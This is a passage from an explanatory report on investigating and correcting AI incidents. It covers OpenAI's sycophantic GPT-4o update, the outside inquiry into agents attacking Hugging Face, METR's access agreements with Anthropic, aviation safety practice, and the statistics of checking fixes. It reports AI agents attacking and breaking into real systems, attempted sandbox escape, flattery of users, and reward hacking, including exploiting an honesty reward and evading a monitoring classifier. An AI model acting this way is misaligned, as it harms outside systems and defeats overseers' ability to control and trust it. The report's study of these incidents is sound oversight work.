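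A CAST analysis should also examine economic pressure. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a deadline, a competitor or the commercial value of pleasing users. Kroll and colleagues find that haste and growth targets contributed to many disasters, which is a reason to ask whether they contributed here but isn't evidence that they did.

### Recommendations beside OpenAI's own

The last step of CAST turns these gaps into changes. The table compares the results with the plans OpenAI published in its two posts.

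| Gap | Recommendation | OpenAI's plan | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch test for sycophancy | Test every version, including in long conversations and with memory on | Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process | The pass mark and the kinds of conversation |
| Testers apparently could not hold a launch | Agree beforehand who can hold one, and on what grounds | Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking, even on qualitative signals | Who decides, and how strong a concern has to be |
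| User ratings both trained and tested the model | Use at least one measure that does not depend on users' approval | Improve A/B tests; give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | Whether any measure is independent of approval |
| The balance of reward signals shifted | Record how far each change favours agreeable answers, alone and combined | Refine training to steer the model away from sycophancy | How to notice the next shift |
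| Full release took two days | Release in stages and set a level of sycophancy that triggers a rollback | In some cases, test first with volunteers | When this applies, and what triggers a rollback |
| Users did not know about the change | Announce changes in behaviour | Announce all updates, with known limitations | Little |
| Use for personal advice had grown | Track its share and review the tests when it rises | Make such use a bigger part of safety work | What prompts a review |

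OpenAI's plans address most of the gaps. Its commitment to block launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good, is the most important because it would have applied in April. But this commitment will be hard to keep without a rule, because managers will again have to choose between a good score and a vague worry, and the score will be easier to defend.

Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that large online services use to limit outages. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. They can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a postmortem. OpenAI could similarly let any two testers who notice the same unexplained change delay a launch for three days while others look for the cause,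 and require anyone who overrides them to explain why in writing.

The plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less than it seems, because someone who enjoys being flattered may stay satisfied for months. A better check would not depend on anyone's approval. It would present each quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and count how often the model supports whoever is asking.

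Adding controls can also make a system harder to understand. Some safety researchers, including Charles Perrow, doubt that more controls make complex systems safer. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that controls can improve safety if analysts derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Each recommendation in the table addresses a specific gap in the control structure, and if OpenAI's records show that a gap did not exist, the corresponding recommendation should be dropped.

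### Records that would test the analysis

The main conclusions depend on OpenAI's account, and specific records could support or overturn each of them.

| Conclusion | Records needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Several changes combined to weaken the primary reward signal | Reward signals, their weights and score logs; versions trained with and without each change | One change alone makes the model just as sycophantic |
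| The A/B test could not detect the problem | Individual ratings, sorted by subject, with a sample of the conversations | Users in personal conversations clearly preferred the old version |
| Testers noticed sycophancy without naming it | Their original notes and example conversations | The notes concern only layout or length |
| Testers could not hold the launch | The launch policy and the record of the decision | They had that right and chose not to use it |
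| Memory made sycophancy worse only in some cases | Replays of both versions, with memory on and off | Memory raises the rate across all kinds of conversation |
| The launch decision was reasonable at the time | Testers' comments on earlier versions; the schedule for the launch | Earlier warnings were usually right, or a deadline ruled out a delay |

The first item would be the most expensive. OpenAI names three changes, so testing every combination means training eight versions of the model. It also says there were others, and five changes would require 32 versions. Investigators could begin with a smaller model, or remove one change at a time from the full combination. The second approach would take only three extra versions for the three named changes. It would show whether removing any one of them is enough to prevent the problem, but not what effect each has alone.

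### Whether a trained model fits the method

In this analysis, GPT-4o is the controlled process at the bottom of the structure. Training and the system prompt act on it, and evaluations and user ratings provide the feedback. This simplification is useful, but a language model differs from a reactor in important ways.

Operators who open a valve know roughly how far the pressure will fall, but a team that changes the weight of a reward signal shifts the probabilities of responses in a vast range of conversations and can learn the result only from samples. A constraint on a model therefore has to include a rate, such as siding with a clearly mistaken user in fewer than 2% of test conversations. No one can enforce or verify a constraint like "must never flatter".

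Leveson's view of software also only partly fits this update. She writes that software does not fail the way a valve does. It does what its developers intended, and losses come mostly from wrong or incomplete requirements. The reward signals behind the update were a kind of requirement, and they apparently favoured answers that users approved of. But nobody wrote a rule telling the model to give in to people, and nobody could have found one by reading the code. Kroll and colleagues ask whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures.

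They also warn against treating a large model as a single component, because doing so lumps together many components, inputs and human choices. Here the new signal, the memory training and the fresher data presumably interacted inside the model. CAST can show that nobody measured the interaction, but investigators need replays and retrained versions of the model to learn how the interaction worked.

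Sometimes the model belongs higher in the structure, as a controller. Mylius includes language model agents among the possible controllers, which is clearly right for an agent that deletes files or sends payments. Investigators then have to describe the agent's process model, and they can infer it more reliably from replays than from the agent's written reasoning. The simpler arrangement works better for the GPT-4o update because the most useful findings concern the people and tests around the model.

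### How much assurance the method can give

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same ideas before anything goes wrong. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw the control structure, and consider how each action in it could become unsafe in any of the four ways described earlier. Mylius argues that developers of advanced AI should try it, because their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA examines the system around a model, so analysts can use it without understanding the model's inner workings. If an incident occurs later, investigators using CAST can start from the control structure already drawn for STPA.

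OpenAI might have caught the gap with STPA. Analysts applying the method to the action "approve the launch" would ask when approval would be hazardous. One answer is when the new version is sycophantic and no test measures sycophancy. They would reach that answer only if they had listed sycophancy as a hazard, because even thorough later steps would not reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of. OpenAI probably would have listed it (inferred), since it had discussed the risk and discouraged the behaviour in its Model Spec.

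Mylius considers the objections that STPA is slow, costly, unfamiliar to AI companies and dependent on judgement. His best reply cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's systems. By Google's own estimate, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about these defects earlier. However, the trial concerned the reliability of Google's services. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems, and he recommends a trial on a real AI system with information from its developers.

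Evidence from other industries is also limited. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. The one she rates most highly was done at a fertiliser plant and compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement whose absence later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA. In a European exercise published by the Joint Research Centre, one team found that CAST gave much more room to organisational factors than Tripod, a method based on failed barriers. The team also found CAST easy, possibly because it had already analysed the accident with Tripod.

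Kroll and colleagues are sympathetic to STAMP but stress that it always represents a system only partially, and that an analysis is valid only within its chosen frame. The more detailed the analysis, the more readily people may assume that a system that passes it is safe. A lack of later problems is also weak evidence of safety, because people notice the problems a control misses but never see most of those it hasn't yet been tested against.

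The goblin case described earlier shows how this could happen at OpenAI. If the company had completed every recommendation about sycophancy by the summer of 2025, its control structure would have looked sound, but that November it would still have found ChatGPT mentioning goblins far more often than before. A reward signal was again the likely source, but a sycophancy test would not have detected it. Monitoring what each reward signal favours, as recommended, might have detected it, but only if someone had thought to look beyond agreeable answers.

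## Who should investigate and what access they need

OpenAI holds most of the records that could confirm or overturn the analysis of the GPT-4o update. After almost any serious incident at a large developer, the developer likewise holds most of the records, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what happened. How much investigators can establish depends on who they are, what they can see and who decides what they publish.

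### Four kinds of investigator

| Investigator | What it can see | What it can publish | Pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Everything the company kept | Whatever management approves | Lawsuits, reputation, loyalty to colleagues |
| Invited outsiders | Whatever the agreement allows | Findings, usually after the company removes confidential details | Short visits, the wish for another invitation, social ties |
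| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, if it knows what to ask for | Often little, because of confidentiality rules | Few specialists, political pressure, staff who fear a fine |
| A standing public investigator | Records and testimony it can compel | A full report, within limits set by law | Its budget, and its need for the industry's expertise |

A company's own team can start within hours and knows where the records are. Its report may also cover more than an outsider's. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period from before the attack to the days after it, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the report omits the prompt that OpenAI gave its agents, and readers can't tell what else is missing. Anthropic reversed its first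 diagnosis, which shows that an internal team can reach an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic still chose which evidence to publish.

Regulators have legal powers that invited outsiders lack. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. The office can also fine the developer, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible. American legislators have mostly asked questions, which a company can answer without handing over any logs. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about restrictions on independent investigators.

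No country appears to have a standing investigator for AI incidents comparable to those for air crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Arnold and Llerena, who want the United States to create one and note that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise. In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives proposed a narrower measure, a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce (Reuters, 2026). Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer that could choose among the accredited ones might still prefer a lenient one.

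### METR's proposal

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* a week after OpenAI took responsibility for its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR wants companies to log all misalignment incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the investigations or reviewing them closely. Companies have to start with logging because there are too many incidents to investigate them all. A single METR report in May 2026 documented 44.

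The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions an investigation should answer. Some concern what happened and why the agent did it:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies of itself?
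- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

Others concern the origin of the behaviour and the remedy:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward it?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably address the causes?

"Motives" here means whatever tendencies in the model best explain its actions, which investigators can test without settling whether a model wants anything.

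METR asks for access to match, so that investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. This would allow the replays described earlier. Investigators would have complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and could interview staff. They would also search the training data with classifiers, which here are AI models instructed to look for a described behaviour. Suppose a search of 100,000 training episodes finds 2,000 in which the model got around a restriction, and 70% of those earned a high score, compared with 30% of the others. Training may then have rewarded getting around restrictions. To test this, the developer could retrain a model without the 2,000 episodes and check whether it gets around restrictions less often. METR lists such experiments, called ablations, as helpful for an even more thorough investigation.

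A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts narrower initial inquiries that establish basic facts sooner. METR has a stake in the proposal because it would probably conduct some of this work itself, but the questions are still sound.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Two of the researchers came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

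The extra visits mattered because the researchers received broader evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way overrepresents the agents that did the most harm. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. To check for gaps, the researchers drew 100 entries at random from a separate record of the agents' activity and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Any outsider who receives evidence selected by a company can run a similar check.

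The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Three people could not read all this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If the average were one million, or about 750,000 words, reading all 1,300 or so at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed a lot of data in one draft figure and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is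 getting harder* (2026), that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. One partial safeguard would be to have a different developer's model analyse a random sample of the transcripts. An open-weight model could do this on OpenAI's own computers, so no transcript would have to leave the company.

The agreement let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report included over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. A statement on the first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

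That statement is valuable, but it covers only what OpenAI removed, not questions the researchers had agreed not to ask or changes they made to emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

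### Whether the inquiry was too narrow

Critics objected that OpenAI had decided almost everything that mattered. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, although Axios points out that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of similar behaviour as early as May. The agreement excluded several of METR's questions from that same week, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Arnold and Llerena add that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion.

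The researchers reply that OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, and that it is worth involving outsiders early. When they complained about missing data, OpenAI invited them back to work with a better dataset. The researchers consider the inquiry an excellent precedent. According to Forlini, their work also contradicted the usual press account of what the agents had been trying to achieve.

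Both sides are largely right because they are judging different things. The inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did during one week. It is not a root cause investigation, and nobody should cite it as evidence that OpenAI has found or corrected the cause. The most serious gap is the lack of access to the sealed model. OpenAI had a reasonable security motive for sealing it, but could have opened one copy on an isolated machine for supervised replays.

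Money was probably a smaller problem than access. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The credits were worth less than 1% of the around $71 million in commitments METR had recently raised. Another donor could replace them, but METR would need OpenAI's permission to get access again.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR's inquiry into the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. METR would have eight weeks, which the two could extend, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR considered necessary. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. Anthropic also published the transcript of the incident it considered most worrying, so researchers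 without an agreement can check part of Anthropic's analysis.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's list of updates from 23 November has no report on these incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it may be incomplete. The two organisations may have extended the work or may still be discussing what to publish.

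Other METR reports on Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers had much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The researchers published a table of what they could and could not discuss. The review without redactions was based on less evidence than the heavily redacted one, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence.

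In mid-October, shortly before either report appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six people receive company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before the announcement, so their review was done under older terms. The November assessment describes a broader right to remove anything non-public, so it may have been done under a separate agreement.

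Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access because the behaviour behind incidents like the Hugging Face attack arises long before a model is finished. Apollo stands to gain because it is preparing to offer such a service, but the argument is good. An embedded team would also already know which records exist when an incident occurs. However, it may have to investigate a company decision that it had observed and not questioned.

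Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, some of whom work in the same building. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's published criteria for independence rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence but do not cover friendships.

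Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and this difference is the strongest part of Gyges's case. Social ties are easier to deal with. METR could publish them for each investigation and exclude anyone close to the people under review. It could not easily exclude everyone who knows someone at Anthropic, because few people have the necessary skills. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

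### How aviation separates safety from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The NTSB establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or give orders to airlines. Those powers belong mainly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

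The NTSB's rules describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, which do not determine blame or liability. Federal law bars the Board's report and the conclusions in it from civil suits for damages, but injured people can still use the investigators' factual reports in court. The manufacturer and the airline may contribute technical staff, who work under the NTSB's direction. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. In the OpenAI inquiry, by contrast, the company under investigation directed more of the process than the investigators did.

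Arnold and Llerena want AI incident investigators to have similar powers, including the power to issue subpoenas, require records to be preserved and hire outside experts such as METR. They would limit these powers with clear triggers, a scope confined to the incident and legal protection for some confidential information. The NTSB's handling of cockpit recordings is a useful model for that protection. The NTSB may not release the audio, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that are relevant to the accident. Congress set that limit, so an airline can't impose a stricter one after an accident.

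Aviation also collects reports of problems that have not yet caused an accident. Ezell and colleagues note that safety-critical fields use such data both to review single cases and to find patterns. Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, so the regulator does not receive the reporters' names. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database.

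Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

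At the pharmacy chain, an engineer may have known for weeks that the leaflet lookup sometimes returned nothing. A confidential reporting system could have revealed this before a customer was hurt. The aviation version protects people from a regulator, but a software engineer has no licence to suspend and is more likely to fear a manager. An AI version would need to protect engineers from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Anonymity would also be harder to keep, since only a few companies train frontier models and a report about a particular monitoring failure might narrow the source to a team of five.

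### Where the comparison fails

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. A crash report can describe a cracked bolt without helping a rival build aircraft, but a full account of why a model misbehaved may have to explain how its developer trained it. Anthropic said it made its redactions in November to avoid helping other developers move faster. A public investigator could read this material under legal protection and publish a list of what it withheld, along with the conclusions that depend on that material.

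Litigation complicates investigations in both fields, but only aviation has settled rules for it. Without such rules, an engineer's frank interview may become evidence against their employer, so company lawyers will advise silence. Banning all use of investigators' material in court would be unfair to families like the Raines, who can't reconstruct a product's behaviour by themselves. Aviation's rules, which distinguish investigators' facts from their conclusions, would be a sensible starting point.

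The company controls the files that make up the evidence from an AI incident, and it may change or withdraw the model within days, as xAI did with Grok. Records can be unreliable even if nobody at the company has altered them. For example, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered some of theirs. A duty to preserve evidence therefore has to cover the model's weights, settings and test environment as well as the logs, with a hash of each file stored outside the company.

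Unlike aircraft crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun the same session on a saved model as often as they need, with one part changed. They lose this advantage if the developer deletes the model or refuses to run it.

Aviation investigators can compare a failed part with an agreed standard. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no such standards exist yet for the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders should publish as much of their evidence as possible and let other scientists judge it. This would also make incompetent or overly friendly evaluators easier to spot. Cotra concedes that the OpenAI report, which she co-wrote, did not include the team's prompts or code.

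### A checklist for independence

The last column applies the questions to the inquiry at OpenAI, where the public terms are detailed enough to judge.

| Question | A good answer | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | Someone outside the company | OpenAI asked them |
| Who set the questions and dates? | The investigators, who can widen both | OpenAI set the dates; seven agreed questions, one added by OpenAI |
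| Who selected the evidence? | The investigators, with a check for gaps | OpenAI, but the researchers requested more and checked for gaps |
| Could they run the models? | Yes, saved copies of all of them | Not the main one |
| Could they interview staff? | Yes, anyone relevant, in private | They spoke with nine researchers |
| Who decided when to stop? | The investigators | Six days, at OpenAI's invitation |
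| Who controlled the text? | The investigators, apart from narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI could remove non-public information; the report includes a redaction statement |
| What could they lose? | Nothing that depends on the findings | Future invitations, as they acknowledge |
| Can others check the work? | Yes, from published evidence and methods | Partly |
| Did they assess the fixes? | Yes | Out of scope |

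Adding up the good answers would be misleading, because each weakness affects different conclusions. Without the model, investigators can't replay the incident, but they can establish a timeline almost as well. If a company can remove text without saying so, readers should distrust any reassuring conclusion, however good the access was. An unfavourable finding that remains after the company's edits deserves more confidence, since the company had a strong reason to dispute it.

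Smaller companies can meet most of these conditions cheaply. The pharmacy chain could ask a hospital pharmacist and an engineer from an unrelated firm to spend a week with the saved copy of its assistant. The chain should pay them a fixed fee in advance and let them interview anyone. The contract should allow it to remove only customers' details and passwords from the report.

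## Correcting the causes and checking that the correction works

An investigation usually produces a list of contributing factors, and the company then decides what to do about each one. Every action needs an owner, a date and a result that would show it had failed. "Improve the leaflet lookup" has none of these. The pharmacy chain could instead write: "By 1 December, the software team will make the assistant refer customers to a pharmacist whenever the lookup returns nothing. The change has failed if the assistant still calls any medicine safe in a test with the lookup switched off."

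### Containment and correction

Containment limits the harm while the causes remain, and correction changes the causes. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted this distinction from cybersecurity to the most capable AI models. They list five kinds of "deployment correction", most of which are containment despite the name: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down.

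The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Action | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Containment** | | | |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Everyone using the new version | Old faults return and other improvements disappear |
| Patch the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Conversations that use the prompt | Unrelated answers may change, and the model may ignore the patch |
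| Restrict a feature or group of users | Minutes to hours | That feature or group | Legitimate users lose access |
| Shut the product down | Minutes to hours | Everyone | People and products that depend on it may come to harm |
| **Correction** | | | |
| Change training data or reward signals | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new model | Other behaviour may shift |
| Add an evaluation | Days to weeks | Later releases | Releases slow down, and teams may tune the model to the test |
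| Change the release rules | Days to weeks | Later releases | Managers face pressure to override them |
| Redesign the product | Days to months | One product | Users may face extra steps |

Most serious incidents need both containment and a fix for the underlying cause. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the protection to similar cases over the next 24 hours, and then take as long as necessary to fix the source. It considers lists of blocked inputs useful only as a temporary measure, because attackers adapt. Containment can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins returned in GPT-5.5.

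Containment becomes more disruptive as more products depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. For established models, they recommend agreeing with important customers on fallbacks, such as an older model or human staff. They also recommend adding exceptions to contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that a developer doesn't feel pressed to restore a dangerous model. Few of these measures work once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can run their own copy.

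### What has followed since 2023

Companies and industry groups have since turned much of this advice into written plans. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents deployment corrections as one layer among several, and stresses that they depend on thresholds and continuous monitoring. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for particular incidents, such as training data poisoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan in which teams contain an incident, investigate it, address its root causes, and hold a retrospective only "if needed".

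O'Brien and colleagues wanted each plan to define what triggers a correction and who can order one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the safety frameworks of leading developers still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. An untested plan also gives little assurance, so a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked companies whether they had tested, in the past year, a worldwide rollback that could be completed within 12 hours.

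Deployers need their own plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a deployer can disable an application or disconnect a compromised tool, but only the provider can retrain the model or restore an earlier version. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with the US government, advises writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before release, because finding a cause can take weeks.

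### Choosing which factors to fix

Sometimes the best factor to fix first is one that contributed less to the incident but can be fixed sooner. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a year. Changing the model's reward signal would prevent 60 of them, more than any other repair, but only the developer can do it and retraining takes nine months. Making the assistant ask customers what else they take would prevent 45, and the chain can do this in two weeks. Because of these delays, retraining would prevent about 15 dangerous answers in the first year, while adding the question would prevent about 43.

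The chain should add the question now and send the developer its evidence about the reward signal. It should also weight the answers by severity, since preventing ten cases of internal bleeding may matter more than preventing forty cases of mild stomach pain.

A repair is more valuable if it still works when something else fails. In the invented replays described earlier, the assistant gave a wrong answer 42% of the time, and supplying the leaflet reduced this to 9%. Suppose the new question reduces it to 12% even with the lookup broken. Repairing the lookup gives a slightly lower rate while the lookup works, but the rate returns to 42% whenever it fails again. If the repaired lookup still fails in more than about one in eleven such conversations, adding the question alone would leave fewer wrong answers than repairing the lookup alone. The chain can afford both repairs and should probably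 make both.

Anthropic found a similar weakness after its models broke into real systems during security tests. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now also uses a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

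Anthropic also asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". This change is easy to make and still works if another layer fails. If someone misconfigures the environment so that the model can reach the internet, the old sentence becomes false and may lead the model to think that real systems are simulated, while the new instruction still applies.

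### Checking the correction

Engineers should first apply the correction and rerun each failed case many times. If the original conversation produced 84 wrong answers in 200 replays and now produces 8, the correction works for that conversation.

They then need to test the correction on varied cases that they didn't use to design it. For the pharmacy, these could include other medicines, misspelled names, customers who write in another language and stored notes with different errors. Someone else should write these cases and keep them from the engineers, who might otherwise unintentionally fit the correction to the test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends turning each incident into regression tests, which engineers run again on every new version. These tests would catch a fault that returns after a rollback or a change of model.

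Corrections can cause new failures, so engineers also have to test ordinary use. If the pharmacy's assistant starts referring every question to a pharmacist, it will give no dangerous answers, but customers may turn to a worse source. A new reward in training can also teach a model new unwanted behavior. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. When the company later added monitoring to its training environments, it had to modify the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

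A correction to training is harder to check because its effect appears only in a later model. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and readmitted them only after repairs. That figure measures how common the faults were, but not whether the repairs changed any model's behaviour. Some faults remained because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

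Anthropic tested whether such faults could matter by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. It had behaved less badly before the extra training. This is good evidence that cheating in training can cause serious misbehaviour, which is a good reason to repair the environments. It doesn't establish that cheating caused the real incidents, and Anthropic treats that explanation as a hypothesis.

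Finally, someone has to monitor the failure rate in live use. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair instead of a single test. The team should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback. If it can tolerate one minor failure in 1,000 sessions, it should expect about three in 3,000. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable trigger. If a failure could kill someone, a single occurrence should trigger a rollback.

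### How many clean sessions are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in one session in 1,000. Even if a repair does nothing, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the next 1,000 sessions will not show the failure. The chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% only after about 3,000 sessions.

The same reasoning works for any rare failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This equals 5% when np is about 3. After n clean sessions, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The team needs 300 clean sessions to show that the rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4,750 sessions in total, instead of 3,000, to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

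A low failure rate after a repair doesn't prove that the repair lowered it. If a company has seen only one failure in 1,000 sessions, the true rate could have been anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Suppose 3,000 clean sessions follow the repair. Even if the failure rate had not changed, a single failure in the 4,000 sessions would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the first 1,000. The clean sessions are evidence that the rate is now below one in 1,000, but only weak evidence that the repair lowered it. Replays of the original case are better evidence, because the failure occurs much more often in them.

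The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the team needs 6,000 apparently clean sessions instead of 3,000. The sessions also have to be reasonably independent, so 3,000 replays of one conversation can't replace 3,000 different conversations.

Most importantly, the sessions have to include the conditions that caused the failure. The pharmacy's lookup returned nothing in 1,300 of 40,000 conversations, or 3.25%. At that rate, 3,000 live conversations would include only about 98 failed lookups, and the chain would have to wait for about 92,000 conversations to see 3,000. It could test the correction much sooner by switching off the lookup in a copy of the system and running 3,000 varied conversations there.

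### How organisations have responded to real incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations, courts and regulators reportedly did after AI incidents. They used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor, each with one news article. GPT-5-mini, a language model, extracted the responses that each article described. It found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. The researchers classified 6,893 of the rest, giving each up to five labels from a list of 32.

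The table gives the share of classified entries with each type of response. The ranges cover the three collections.

| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Reporting or disclosure of the incident | 29.2–42.1% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
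| Training or support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The classification is fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model agreed with each of them slightly more than they agreed with each other. However, all three worked from the category names without the definitions, so they could have shared the same misunderstandings. In a separate check, about 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the article.

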